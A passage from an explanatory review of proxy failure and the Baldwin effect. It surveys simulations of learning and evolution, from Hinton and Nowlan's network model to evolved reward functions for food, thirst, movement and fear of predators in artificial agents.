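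Selection has an advantage over learning because it depends on fitness itself. In a commentary printed with the article, the biologist David Haig observes that fitness becomes visible only after the fact, which also means no animal can learn to fake it.

### Repairs and the proxy treadmill

Animals could protect themselves by using several signals at once. Suppose a food must satisfy two independent signals, each wrong about one food in 100. Both will be wrong about only one food in 10,000, so an animal that samples 300 foods has a 3 per cent chance of meeting such a food, compared with 95 per cent if it relied on one signal. In another of the commentaries, the neuroscientist Zeb Kurth-Nelson and colleagues consider such diversity a central defence. They describe separate circuits for feeding, drinking and mating in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, and argue that these goals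 track fitness better in balance than when one dominates, as in addiction.

Braganza and colleagues agree that the strengths of one signal can make up for the weaknesses of another, but they do not think this removes the problem. If an animal's choices are consistent, all its signals can be described as a single combined score, and that score can fail too. A drug that acts where the signals come together would bypass the defence. They allow that hunger and thirst might rank the options differently without any common scale, in which case there would be no single score to exploit. In some simulations they cite, learners with several separate goals did better than learners with one, particularly when the environment kept changing.

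Satiety limits the damage from the decoy instead of preventing the mistake. An animal that tires of any one food after ten meals will lose only ten meals to the decoy, but it will also leave the best real food after ten meals. John and colleagues report a related conclusion from economic models, that the easier it is for employees to distort a performance measure, the less their pay should depend on it.

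A later check can correct the first impression. For example, after an animal eats a sweet food, signals from its gut indicate how much nourishment the food contained. This correction works only if the animal survives the first meal and can connect the later signal with the right food.

A repair may not last when another organism gains from the cue. John and colleagues call the resulting arms race the *proxy treadmill*. Their main example is pregnancy in primates. The mother's body originally used luteinizing hormone as a sign that an embryo was viable. Embryos evolved to produce a second hormone, chorionic gonadotropin, which activates the same receptor, and this improved their chances of survival. Mothers' bodies came to require more of it, embryos produced still more, and mutations made the hormone last longer in the blood. Mothers' bodies now require the enormous amounts that embryos produce.

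The ecologist Keith Harris argues in his commentary that whether the treadmill starts depends on how fast three things change, namely how much the sender invests in the signal, how efficiently it can produce the signal, and how strongly the receiver prefers it. Signals that take a lot of resources to produce can stay reliable if the amount required is fixed and the receiver's preference adjusts quickly. They inflate if senders find ways to produce them with fewer resources, and an inflated signal can persist for a long time if the preference changes slowly. An inborn liking changes only over generations, so on this analysis it should be easy to exploit for a long time.

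### Do heuristics fail in the same way?

The psychologist Bruce Burns objects in his commentary that people constantly use proxies without making them less reliable. A *heuristic* replaces a hard question with an easier one. For example, people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. This sometimes misleads them, but the heuristic does not get worse with use. Burns suggests that it keeps working because memory has no goals that conflict with those of the person deciding, whereas the residents of Hanoi wanted an income more than they wanted fewer rats. If so, the remedy is to align the goals rather than look for a better proxy.

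Braganza and colleagues reply that they prefer not to extend their theory to heuristics. They define a proxy as a quantity, partly because this lets them use the mathematics of optimisation and partly because feedback amplifies whatever produces more of the quantity. They agree that shared goals help when the agents are people, but say that in most other cases the agents have no such goals to align.

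Their reply is partly a matter of definition, but Burns's observation fits the theory better than he suggests. Nothing rewards memory for making examples easy to recall, so the first of the two conditions for proxy failure is not met. His explanation, conflicting goals, works for Hanoi but not for the decoy, which has no goals. The decoy does harm because each taste makes the animal more likely to eat it again. Heuristics can still fail in new surroundings, as when heavy news coverage makes a rare event seem common.

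Ainslie objects that addiction and ordinary choice both work through reward, so the article does not explain how to tell them apart. He proposes using the word "hijacking" only when the preference is temporary, as when someone wants a drug now but at other times would rather not take it. This is a sensible test of whether a reward serves the person, but it does not settle whether the reward serves fitness, because a lasting preference can also reduce the number of offspring. Ainslie accepts that only this eventual effect would distinguish such a preference from a normal goal.

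The theory's main weakness is that it does not predict how often or how badly proxies fail. John and colleagues acknowledge that their central hypothesis, that proxy and goal are less likely to coincide in more complex systems, still needs rigorous testing. They also acknowledge that it is unclear what a formal model of the whole mechanism would look like. Most of their examples are cases that someone noticed because a proxy had failed. Nobody has made a comparable list of proxies that kept working, which might be much longer than the list of failures for an animal in its ancestral surroundings.

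## Simulations of learning and evolution together: the Baldwin effect

In Russell's six-digit example of how learning could speed up evolution, the best instinctive animal has the code 472116. If the genes set all six digits, there are a million possible codes. If the genes set only the first three and each animal learns the rest during its life, there are only a thousand possible beginnings. In a population of 1,000 animals with random genes, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one animal's code will start with 472, but only a 0.1 per cent chance that one will be born with the whole code.

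There are still a million combinations, since each of the thousand beginnings can go with any of a thousand endings. But an animal can try many endings in one life, and each try takes much less time and energy than producing another animal. The example assumes that the animal notices when it has found the right ending. Selection also can't find the first three digits step by step, because an animal with 471 does no better than one with 999. The best-known simulation of the Baldwin effect avoids this last problem by letting the genes determine how much to leave to learning.

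### Hinton and Nowlan's simulation

*How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) simulated organisms with a small neural network of 20 possible connections, each with its own gene. Every gene comes in three forms, or *alleles*. One makes the connection present, another makes it absent, and the third, "?", leaves a switch that the organism can set for itself. Only one of the 2²⁰ (about a million) possible networks helps an organism reproduce, and the others are equally useless. A present or absent allele is correct if it matches the good network and wrong if it doesn't, while a "?" allele is called open.

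During its life, each organism has up to 1,000 trials. In each trial it sets all its switches at random. If the result is the good network, it stops and keeps those settings. An organism with even one wrong gene can never succeed.

Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014), in *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution*, repeated the simulation and give its fitness formula as

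w = 1 + 19 × (1,000 − g)/1,000

where g is the number of trials that the organism needed. An organism that never succeeds has a fitness of 1, and one born with all 20 correct genes has a fitness of 20. The higher its fitness, the more often an organism mates. Each offspring takes its genes from one parent up to a random point and from the other parent after that. It inherits open alleles as open, without the settings that its parents found. There is no mutation.

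The simulation starts with 1,000 organisms, whose genes are on average 25 per cent correct, 25 per cent wrong and 50 per cent open. Only about three founders have no wrong gene, and those three have about 13 open switches each, so even they need luck to find the good network. Averaged over the possible numbers of open switches, the chance that at least one founder finds it is roughly 43 per cent. If the organisms could not learn, one of them would have to be born with all 20 genes correct, which has about a one in a billion chance of happening.

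With learning, the wrong alleles disappear within about 20 generations, according to Houghton's summary in *Cooperation as well as learning* (2024). By then the population has produced about 20,000 organisms, far fewer than the million possible networks. Hinton and Nowlan report that evolution without learning never solved the problem.

### How learning guides selection

Without learning, an organism with nineteen correct genes has a fitness of 1, the same as an organism with none, so selection cannot favour it. Learning changes this, as the following figures show for organisms whose other genes are all correct.

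| Open switches | Chance of success in 1,000 trials | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% | 1.01 |
| 15 | 3% | 1.3 |
| 10 | 62% | 7.9 |
| 9 | 86% | 11.7 |
| 8 | 98% | 15.2 |
| 5 | almost 100% | 19.4 |
| 1 | almost 100% | 19.96 |
| 0 | born with the network | 20 |

Ten open switches have 1,024 combinations, so a random trial fails with probability 1,023/1,024. The chance that all 1,000 trials fail is (1,023/1,024)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 38 per cent, which leaves a 62 per cent chance of success. An organism with one more correct gene has half as many combinations to try, so it succeeds more often and sooner, and its average fitness is nearly 50 per cent higher. This gives selection a gradient to follow, which Hinton and Nowlan compare to looking for a needle in a haystack when someone tells you that you are getting close.

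Cooperation can also create such a gradient, even without learning. Houghton put organisms that could not learn into random groups of four. A group succeeded if, for each of the 20 genes, at least one member had the correct allele. The average number of correct genes quickly rose from 6 to 16. The gradient apparently arises because an incomplete set of correct genes is still useful when either learning or other group members can make up for the missing ones.

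### Why the last genes stay open

The Baldwin effect often includes genetic assimilation, in which a learned trait becomes inborn. The simulation supports this part much less well, because the selective advantage of fixing another allele almost disappears as organisms approach maximum fitness. Replacing the last open allele with a correct one raises average fitness from 19.96 to 20, an advantage of only 0.2 per cent, because an organism with one open allele finds the right setting in about two trials. Hinton and Nowlan themselves wrote that there is very little selective pressure to fix the last few connections.

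In Houghton's summary, the population settles at about 45 per cent open and 55 per cent correct alleles, or roughly nine open switches per organism. Weak selection can't be the whole reason, since going from nine open switches to eight would still raise average fitness from 11.7 to 15.2. The population has probably also lost the correct allele at some positions. A few successful organisms leave most of the descendants, and without mutation a lost allele can't come back.

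Houghton's groups stalled in a similar way. With 16 correct genes per member, a group has a 97 per cent chance of success, so more correct genes add little. When Houghton gave an extra advantage to individual organisms that had all 20 correct genes, the average rose quickly to 20. A trait therefore becomes inborn only if having it without help is noticeably better than getting it with help.

### What did the simulation prove?

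Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, argue that Hinton and Nowlan showed only that selection favours the ability to learn, which is hardly surprising. Demonstrating genetic assimilation would also require the open alleles to disappear. In one of Fontanari and Santos's runs, every individual had an open allele at one position by generation 91, after which the network could never become fully inborn.

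They therefore ran the simulation a great many times, following each successful run until all the organisms were identical. With learning, all 20 genes became correct throughout the population in about 17 per cent of runs. They estimated the chance of this happening without learning at about one in ten million, by extending a curve fitted to runs that started with more correct alleles.

But in their earlier work with Szathmáry, a population that could not learn did about as well. The non-learners started with different genes in the two papers.

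| Starting alleles | Can the organisms learn? | Chance that all 20 genes become correct | Average generations when they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% correct, 25% wrong, 50% open | Yes | 17% | 2,026 |
| 25% correct, 25% wrong, 50% open | No | about 0.00001% | not reported |
| 50% correct, 50% wrong | No | 17% | 174 |

An open allele is useless to an organism that can't learn, so the non-learners in the second row effectively start with 75 per cent wrong alleles. In the third row, half of the open alleles have become correct and half wrong. The large benefit of learning therefore depends on which alleles organisms would have had in place of the open ones, which the model can't determine. If they would have had a random mixture of correct and wrong alleles, learning doesn't make the network more likely to become inborn, and makes the process take more than ten times as long. Learners still benefit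 because they can use the network long before it is inborn.

Santos and colleagues also found a mistake in the original argument. Hinton and Nowlan thought that mating would break up a complete set of correct genes, so that without learning, an organism with the set would leave on average fewer than one descendant that also had it. But the join between the two parents' genes sometimes falls near one end, so the offspring needs only a few correct genes from the other parent. About one in 19 matings with a random partner produces a complete set, and an organism with a fitness of 20 mates so often that it leaves about two such offspring in a large population. The set therefore tends to spread once it appears. In a version of the model where genes could separate at several points, this held as long as neighbouring genes separated in fewer than about 16 per cent of matings.

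Population size also matters. With about 10,000 non-learning organisms, again starting from half correct alleles, the correct genes took over in at least 99 per cent of runs. With 100,000, they took 28 generations on average, about as long as the learners needed to find the network. A thousand learners with 1,000 trials each test up to a million networks per generation, so in this comparison one extra organism was as useful as about ten trials. Hinton and Nowlan had suggested that a trial could be almost as useful as a new organism. Learning may still be more efficient, since producing an organism surely takes more than ten times the resources of one trial.

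The number of trials has to suit the problem. If the network had 30 connections and the organisms still had 1,000 trials, a population of learners, however large, would need more than a thousand generations, because a typical organism would have about 15 open switches and seldom succeed. Learning can also be too easy. Fontanari and Santos found that with 20 genes, the network was most likely to become inborn when organisms had about 250 trials, since more trials make open switches less of a handicap. But when they let organisms inherit different numbers of trials, selection favoured the larger numbers, which made it less likely that the whole population would end up with the skill inborn.

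### When learning slows evolution

According to *Undermining the Baldwin expediting effect* (Ancel, 2000), the models in which learning speeds up evolution assume an extreme case, where a single form has high fitness and all others are equally bad. Hinton and Nowlan had accepted this limit, writing that the effect is of little interest to biologists who believe that evolution normally climbs smooth hills, where each small step raises fitness.

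On such a hill, learning can slow selection down. If an animal's fitness equals its number of correct settings, one born with 11 has a 10 per cent advantage over one born with 10. If each can learn five more, they end up with 16 and 15, and the advantage shrinks to less than 7 per cent. If both can learn all 20 without effort, they are equally fit, and selection favours neither animal's genes. Mayley called this the *hiding effect* in 1997. Baldwin expected something similar for the species that learns to grasp with its thumbs, where learning removes the need for an instinct.

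Paenke and colleagues showed in 2007 that learning speeds up evolution towards a better trait if it multiplies the fitness of the better genotype by more than that of the worse one, and slows it down if it multiplies it by less. In Hinton and Nowlan's model, learning multiplies average fitness by 11.7 for an organism with nine open switches and by 7.9 for one with ten, so it widens the gap. On the smooth hill, it multiplies fitness by 1.45 for the better animal and by 1.5 for the worse one, so it narrows the gap. Learning can therefore have opposite effects on the same species at different times. In the table above, it helps selection most when many switches are open, and hardly at all when only one or two are open.

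Keesing and Stork (1990), in *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks*, found the same result in networks that had to recognise patterns. The genes evolved fastest when the networks had an intermediate amount of training, and slowly when they learned nothing or too much.

Whether the trait then becomes inborn depends on the disadvantages of learning. Turney, in *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect*, complains that researchers have concentrated on the benefits of learning, and lists ten trade-offs between learning and instinct. Learning takes energy, and an animal that hasn't finished learning to defend itself is easy to kill. Learning also requires the right experiences, which an unlucky animal may never have. But instinctive behaviour adapts poorly to change, and several genes may have to change at once for a new behaviour to be inborn from the start. Turney thinks learning is often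 better while a behaviour is new, and that instinct is better later if the surroundings stay the same.

These results suggest that learning should speed up genetic change when partial versions of a trait are nearly useless without learning, the population is too small to find the complete version by chance, and animals with better genes learn noticeably faster or more reliably. Learning should slow genetic change when partial versions already help and learning makes up for most of what they lack. For the trait to become inborn, having to learn it must also remain a disadvantage, and the same behaviour must stay right for many generations.

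It is unclear how often real species meet these conditions. Santos and colleagues say there is no clear evidence of the full Baldwin effect in nature. They discuss the dark-eyed junco, a small bird that established a new population on the California coast. Yeh and Price argued that the birds succeeded partly because they could adjust their breeding season. This is a good example of plasticity helping animals in a new place, but Yeh and Price did not show that the new season had become inborn. Selection experiments on fruit flies can test more directly whether a plastic response becomes inborn.

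### How this differs from inheriting what was learned

Morgan had already explained how genetic assimilation can look like the inheritance of acquired traits. Turney illustrates the difference with a short-necked animal that stretches to reach leaves on a tall tree. In Lamarck's theory, its offspring would have slightly longer necks, but in the Baldwin effect they inherit only the ability to stretch.

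Hinton and Nowlan point out a serious obstacle to direct inheritance, which might seem more efficient because each generation would keep what the last one had found. Genes affect behaviour through a long process of growth and learning. Even if an organism could rewrite its genes, it could make a learned skill inborn only by running this process backwards to work out which genetic changes would produce the skill. Turney met the same problem in a computer program whose "genes" set the preferences of a learning method, which then produced a decision tree from data. Going from preferences to a tree was easy, but he knew of no method for going from a good tree back to the preferences.

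The obstacle disappears if the inherited information and the learned information have the same form. Wu, Li and Yu (2026), in *Inherited Learning in an Artificial Ecology*, simulated organisms that rest, harvest food or divide on a grid. Each organism is born with a table of preferences and changes a copy of it through experience. When it divides, it adds some of what it has learned to the table its offspring inherits. In one test, the population could make 512 such changes in total. All 20 runs filled at least 95 per cent of the grid, after an average of 2,290 rounds. With random changes of the same size in the same situations, 18 runs did so, and the average was 7,160 rounds even with the two failures counted as 20,000 rounds each. When Wu and colleagues let newborns keep their inherited tables but erased the preferences they acted on, only 6 of 20 runs succeeded, though faster learning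 made up for most of this loss.

Inheriting what parents learned therefore helped mainly because newborns didn't have to learn it again. Animals that evolve as Baldwin described don't have this benefit. Even in the simulation, this inheritance wasn't always an advantage, since populations with random changes filled the grid sooner in some settings.

### Two recent tests

Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, used larger networks and did not let them inherit learned changes. In each generation they trained the networks briefly, scored them, and bred the next generation from the best performers' connection strengths before training, with small random changes. One task was to learn which attributes belong to which plants and animals. Networks without any evolutionary history needed 1,597 rounds of training on average,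 while networks with 4,000 generations of evolution needed 148.

The evolved networks were nevertheless no better at the task before training. In another task, networks had to balance a pole on a moving platform for up to 1,000 time steps. Without training, networks that had evolved with learning for 2,000 generations balanced it for about five steps, compared with seven for random networks. Networks that evolved without learning reached the 1,000-step maximum in the same number of generations.

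Midler and Pan Vazquez present the faster learning as support for the Baldwin effect. It does support the general idea that learning changes which genes selection favours, since selection here favoured networks that learned quickly. But they measured how evolution affects the speed of learning, whereas Russell's claim is about how learning affects the speed of evolution. On the pole task, learning seems to have prevented the skill from becoming inborn, as the hiding effect would predict, because selection acted only on what the networks could do after training.

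*Personality Requires Struggle* (Resendez Prado, 2026) compares evolution with and without learning more directly, using chess-playing agents. Each agent is a set of small evolved networks that choose among the moves suggested by a fixed chess program. In one condition, the networks also adjust their connections during a game, but their offspring don't inherit the adjustments. After 50 generations, ten populations with learning had an average fitness of 0.471 and ten without it had 0.485, a difference well within the range expected by chance. The learners were still improving about eight times as fast as the others at the end, so they might have overtaken them later. Resendez Prado accepts that the learners may simply have been slower.

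He also reports partial genetic assimilation in one evolved agent. With its learning switched off, the agent still chose the expected move 44 per cent of the time, compared with 22.5 per cent for the chess program without any evolved networks. This is weak evidence, because the populations that never learned averaged almost 42 per cent, so ordinary selection could have produced the inborn part of the skill. He doesn't claim to have demonstrated the full Baldwin effect, which he says would require following the genes for hundreds of generations.

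A second agent played worse when it could learn. With learning switched on, its win rate fell from 34 to 25 per cent against the weakest opponent and from 25 to 4 per cent against a stronger one. Learning may well have hurt it because it had evolved to win with unexpected moves, while the signals that guided its learning mostly rewarded expected moves and never rewarded winning itself.

### The organism must recognise success

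Hinton and Nowlan's organisms always recognize the good network when they find it. Without that ability, 1,000 trials would be almost useless, because an organism might find the right settings in trial 400 and lose them in trial 401. If an organism recognized the good network but also mistook nine useless ones for it, and all ten were equally easy to reach, it would stop at a useless network nine times out of ten.

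The simulation gives its organisms a perfect evaluator. Hinton and Nowlan acknowledge in a footnote that learning is effective only if an organism can recognise the good network, or at least tell when its settings have improved. This ability, they write, "must precede the Baldwin effect". So the effect can't explain how animals first came to have an inner measure of success, although it may help to refine one that already exists. They add that some traits that are now inborn may once have been goals that an organism's ancestors had to reach by learning.

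## Simulations in which the reward function evolves

Hinton and Nowlan gave their organisms a perfect evaluator, but other researchers have let the evaluator evolve. In these simulations, an agent's genes set its reward function, which stays the same for life, and the agent uses it to learn how to behave. The agent receives no information about how its actions will affect its number of offspring, but reward functions that lead agents into harm become rarer.

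Simulations differ in how they select agents. In some, agents gain energy by eating, breed when they have plenty and die when they run out. In others, the program chooses the next parents using a fitness score that the agents cannot observe.

### Ackley and Littman's agents

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, put agents on a grid with plants to eat, predators, walls, and trees to hide in. According to Mitchell and Forrest (1993), in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*, each agent has two small neural networks. The evaluation network, whose connections stay fixed throughout the agent's life, converts what the agent senses into a number rating how good its situation is. The action network uses the same information to choose a step in one of four directions. Genes set the action network's connections at birth, and learning then changes them.

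After each step, the agent compares its new evaluation with the previous one. If the evaluation has risen, the agent becomes more likely to take that step in the same situation, and if it has fallen, less likely. An agent whose evaluation is, say, 0.3 when a plant is four squares away and 0.5 when the plant is next to it will learn to approach plants. If the two numbers were swapped, it would learn to walk away from plants and starve. Strictly speaking, the evaluation works like an inborn value, and the reward is the change in it from one step to the next.

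Ackley told Kevin Kelly in an interview for *Out of Control* that he had looked for the least informative teacher possible and had settled on death. An agent can't learn from its own death, but it can learn from the evaluation network, which gives it feedback after every step.

Ackley and Littman compared how long populations of agents survived. On average, those that both learned and evolved survived longest. Those that only learned survived almost as long, and those that only evolved died out much sooner. The success of learning alone is odd, because selection had presumably not improved those agents' evaluations.

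Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt this world in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* because the original paper reported few settings and no statistical tests. They ran each kind of population 4,000 times and stopped every run at 2,000 steps.

| Population | Average survival in steps |
|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
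| Random networks, no learning or evolution | 905 |
| Random walk | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

Learning alone again did nearly as well as learning with evolution, and evolution alone did worse than walking at random. But the original runs could last for more than three million steps, so evolution had hardly any time to act here. The form of the agents' networks also mattered more than evolution did. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the networks with short lists of rules, populations that learned and evolved survived for 1,277 steps, and those that only learned for 1,149. These comparisons are good evidence that learning helps in this world, but they provide little evidence about how good the evolved evaluations were.

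### When an evaluation is no longer needed

Ackley and Littman also followed the genes that affected how agents responded to food. In early generations, the genes for evaluating food stayed much the same across the population, while those for the action network's starting connections varied. Later, the pattern reversed. According to the explanation Mitchell and Forrest report, agents at first had to learn to approach food, and could do so only if they evaluated being near food as good. Once agents approached food from birth, a faulty evaluation did less harm, so selection stopped removing it.

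Ackley and Littman interpreted this as a version of the Baldwin effect. They also described *shielding*, in which good inborn behaviour protects a poor evaluation from selection. This is the reverse of the hiding effect, where learning protects poor inborn behaviour. An agent with a decayed evaluation could do well while its surroundings stayed the same, but if they changed and it had to learn again, it would learn the wrong things. Mitchell and Forrest caution that nobody had fully analysed the change in the food genes or measured how strong the effect was.

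### Sixteen states and four actions

Batali and Grundy thought that Ackley and Littman had made the evaluation network's task too easy by including the agent's health and energy among its inputs. Those two quantities determined whether the agent bred or died. In Batali and Grundy's own simulations, an agent senses only which of 16 numbered states it is in, encoded as four binary digits, and chooses among four actions. Each state adds 1, 0 or −1 to a fitness score that the agent never receives, and the digits don't indicate which states are good.

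One of their designs resembles Ackley and Littman's. An inherited reinforcement network scores the state that follows each action. A score above 0.5 makes the agent more likely to repeat the action, and any other score makes it less likely. Each population had 60 agents, and the first generation started with random connections. The program chose parents according to their average fitness over their whole lives, so time spent learning counted against an agent.

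The researchers built three worlds. In "count-flip", each action changes one of the state's four digits, and the state's fitness depends on how many are 1. In "mod-inc", the actions add 0, 1, 2 or 3 to the state's number, and fitness follows a cycle of three states. In "small-world", fitness follows a cycle of four states, and the effects of actions follow a cycle of three. The table shows this design's average fitness after 200 generations, over ten runs. In each round of learning, the agent met every state once.

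| World | No learning | 100 rounds of learning | 500 rounds of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count-flip | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Mod-inc | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Small-world | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Learning clearly helped only in small-world. In mod-inc the differences could have been due to chance, and in count-flip 100 rounds of learning made the agents slightly worse. The researchers also tried two designs in which agents predict the result of each action before choosing. Learning helped one of these in small-world after 500 rounds, but it never significantly helped the other. In count-flip and mod-inc, that second design did best when its behaviour was entirely inborn.

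These worlds stay the same from one generation to the next, so agents don't need to learn in order to cope with changing surroundings. Learning can help only by making the problem easier. Batali and Grundy explain that it does this by dividing the problem, so that evolution finds which states are good and each agent learns where its actions lead. In small-world both tasks are fairly simple, but going straight from a state to the best action is harder because the two cycles are out of step. In the other worlds, dividing the problem made it no easier.

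The behaviour of agents in small-world also became increasingly inborn. In one design, agents in generation 400 did better before any learning than agents in generation 20 did after 100 rounds of learning.

In the design that resembles Ackley and Littman's, the correlation between an evaluation and true fitness rose to just over 0.7 in small-world, where 1 would be a perfect match, but only to about 0.4 in mod-inc and 0.25 in count-flip. In a further test, newborns inherited their evaluations but started with random behaviour. This lowered their fitness, but in the design that had relied most on inborn behaviour, the evaluations became more accurate, because agents could now improve only by learning. This supports the idea behind shielding, that selection keeps a reward function accurate only to the extent that behaviour depends on it.

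### Useful mistakes

Batali and Grundy examined one agent that had evolved in small-world. Its evaluation gave scores close to 1 to the four good states (0, 4, 8 and 12), but it also gave high scores to states 2, 10 and 14, which are neutral.

This error helped the agent in state 12, where two of the four actions lead to the harmful state 13 and the others lead to the neutral states 14 and 15. The agent's evaluation gave state 14 an inflated score of 0.75 and scored 13 and 15 near zero, so the agent learned to move to 14 and avoid the harm. The learning rule treats each action as either right or wrong, with no grade in between, so if all three scores had been below 0.5, it would have discouraged every action alike.

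That can't be the whole explanation, because an agent of another design overrated the same three states although it learned from exact scores. The researchers suggest that high scores for neutral states also draw an agent back to a smaller set of states, which it then gets to know better. The mistakes were useful, but they may have evolved partly because they were easy to make. Both evaluations gave high scores to every even-numbered state except 6 and low scores to all the odd ones, which is almost the rule "the last binary digit is 0". A small network can easily evolve such a rule, which separates all the good states from all the harmful ones.

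In the third design, agents learned a model of where their actions led and used their evaluation to choose among the predicted states. These models became less accurate over the generations, even as the agents' fitness rose. One agent's model merged the 16 states into eight pairs, but the states in each pair had the same fitness, so the agent lost nothing and had less to learn. Batali and Grundy concluded that in their worlds there seemed to be "no adaptive benefit to accurate representations". They think this is partly an accident of history, because early evaluations were too poor for an accurate model to help, and later evaluations evolved to work with the distorted models already there. They also report that Nolfi and Parisi (1993) had a similar result, in which the teaching signals that evolved inside simulated agents were unpredictable but still useful.

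### Why thirst should be unpleasant

Theory predicts useful inaccuracies of this kind, since the optimal reward function for a limited learner can differ from fitness. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) searched for such a function by having a computer try 3,240 reward functions and measure the fitness each one produced, without simulating evolution.

Their agent lives on a grid of 36 squares, divided into four rooms. One corner always has food and another always has water, but the corners differ from one lifetime to the next. Eating relieves the agent's hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking ends its thirst, but thirst has a 10 per cent chance of returning at each later step. Water adds nothing to fitness directly, but a thirsty agent cannot eat.

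The best reward function gave the agent these scores at each step:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The top row matters more, because it shows that a hungry agent loses an extra 0.04 per step if it is also thirsty, although thirst has no direct effect on fitness. Every reward function that did better than the best one based on fitness alone included such a penalty. In the bottom row, thirst seems to make a meal better, but the agent is so rarely free of hunger that the researchers left these cases out when they measured the effect of thirst.

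With unlimited time, this kind of learner should find the best behaviour for whatever reward it has, so a reward for eating should eventually have been enough. But it lives for only 75,000 steps, and the link between drinking and eating is hard to learn. Even the nearest corners are at least five steps apart, so an agent that has just drunk has at most a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵) of reaching the food before it gets thirsty again. If food and water are in opposite corners, the chance is at most 35 per cent. An agent that finds thirst unpleasant has a reason to drink even if it doesn't then eat.

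Fitness was highest with a penalty of 0.04 and fell when the penalty was larger or smaller. Some reward functions kept the agent free of thirst for far longer than the best one did, but they rewarded this so strongly that the agent neglected to eat. So even a reward for the right thing can lead to proxy failure if it is too strong.

The simplest candidate, a positive score for not being hungry and zero for everything else, did very badly. Singh and colleagues think this is because it contains no negative scores. When ordinary steps score slightly below zero, actions the agent hasn't tried look better than those it has, so it explores.

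In their longer paper on intrinsic motivation, Singh and colleagues apply the same reasoning to curiosity. Under some conditions, hungry rats explore new places instead of eating, and rats will cross an electrified grid to reach a new place. Monkeys press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. This behavior counts against the psychologist Clark Hull's theory that all motivation comes from bodily needs such as hunger, or from things that an animal has learned to associate with meeting them. Learned rewards also fade unless the animal keeps meeting them together with the original reward, but the chance to explore doesn't fade. On this evidence, exploring is a primary reward like food. Singh and colleagues conclude that there is no sharp line between rewards like exploring and rewards like food, because primary rewards differ only in how directly they serve reproduction.

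### Food, movement and two kinds of agent

The computer in the thirst experiment could compare every candidate reward function. Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death*, left the choice to births and deaths. Their agents are circles that move around a flat world and sense nearby objects. An agent with little energy is more likely to die, and one with plenty is more likely to have a child. The child takes 40 per cent of its parent's energy and inherits its reward function with small random changes. An agent's reward at each step is

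r = w₁ × (food eaten) + 0.01 × w₂ × (strength of movement)

and its genes set w₁ and w₂. The researchers expected w₁ to become positive, like the pleasure of eating, and w₂ negative, like fatigue.

Starting from random values, the reward for food became positive, but the reward for movement split into two kinds, one slightly negative and the other strongly positive. The positive kind surprised the researchers, because agents rewarded for movement itself can waste energy. This waste may not have mattered much. An active agent uses two or three times as much energy as one at rest, but a single item of food still lasts it 300 to 500 steps, and an agent that never stops moving will keep running into food. When food was sparser or moved from time to time, smaller rewards for movement evolved.

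Some worlds also contained poor food, with a fifth of the normal energy, or poisonous food, which took energy away. The reward for normal food evolved reliably there too, but rewards for the other kinds were unstable. This is consistent with selection correcting severe errors quickly and mild ones slowly. An agent that isn't rewarded for eating normal food starves, while one that is rewarded too much for eating poor food only wastes some time.

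### Fear of predators but not of pitfalls

In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, Kanagawa and Doya (2025) added predators, whose reward functions evolved too. Each agent's genes set its rewards for eating, for moving, for being close to prey it can see, and for being close to predators it can see. "Fear" here means only that the last of these rewards is negative. Newborns start with random networks, so behaviour can't become inborn and take over from the reward function the way it did in Ackley and Littman's world.

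Inherited fear of predators should be valuable here, since no prey can learn from being eaten. After nearly 500 generations of prey, this fear was common in three of the five runs. In the other two, most prey had a positive reward for seeing predators. Those prey also had a strong positive reward for seeing other prey, and the researchers suggest that staying in groups made individual escape less important.

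Both kinds of prey lived side by side in every run. In one run, the population split about halfway through. One branch formed larger groups and mostly had a positive reward for seeing predators. The other was more fearful and solitary, turned away more sharply when a predator came close, and eventually became more numerous. When the researchers gave predators wider mouths, which made hunting easier, prey evolved stronger fear and more attraction to one another. With more food in the world, most prey had a positive reward for seeing predators, even though there were more predators. Extinctions were frequent, however, so this last result comes from only the 5 of 13 runs that stayed stable.

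In most runs, predators with the widest mouths evolved a negative reward for eating. The researchers suggest that this restraint kept the prey from running out, and in one run that they excluded, greedy predators did die out after the number of prey collapsed. This explanation is incomplete, because a greedy predator among restrained ones should still eat more and leave more offspring, unless it mainly exhausts the prey around its own family. According to *Out of Control*, Ackley had come across a similar conflict when he edited the genes of some evolved agents so that they could use resources the others had missed. The edited agents did better as individuals than any agents before them, but their populations were always smaller.

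In a separate test, Kanagawa and Doya replaced the predators with stationary pitfalls. An agent that touched one lost 10 units of energy, the amount in ten items of food. In all five reported runs, agents evolved a positive reward for seeing pitfalls. Food tended to collect around the pitfalls, so agents that approached them found more to eat, although many died there.

The researchers conclude that fear may depend on predators that hunt, kill and multiply. That is plausible, but the pitfalls differed from the predators in all these ways and also changed where the food was, so the experiment can't separate the causes. Which rewards could evolve may matter just as much. The agents could evolve a like or dislike of seeing a pitfall, but not of touching one, and disliking the sight would also have kept them away from the food. An animal that feels pain on contact can learn to feed near a hazard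 without falling in, so it may not need to fear the sight of it.

### From small worlds to brains

Hinton and Nowlan left open whether a usable reward function could evolve from random beginnings. These simulations show that it can, without anyone telling the agents what fitness is, as long as births and deaths, or the choice of parents, depend on what the agents do.

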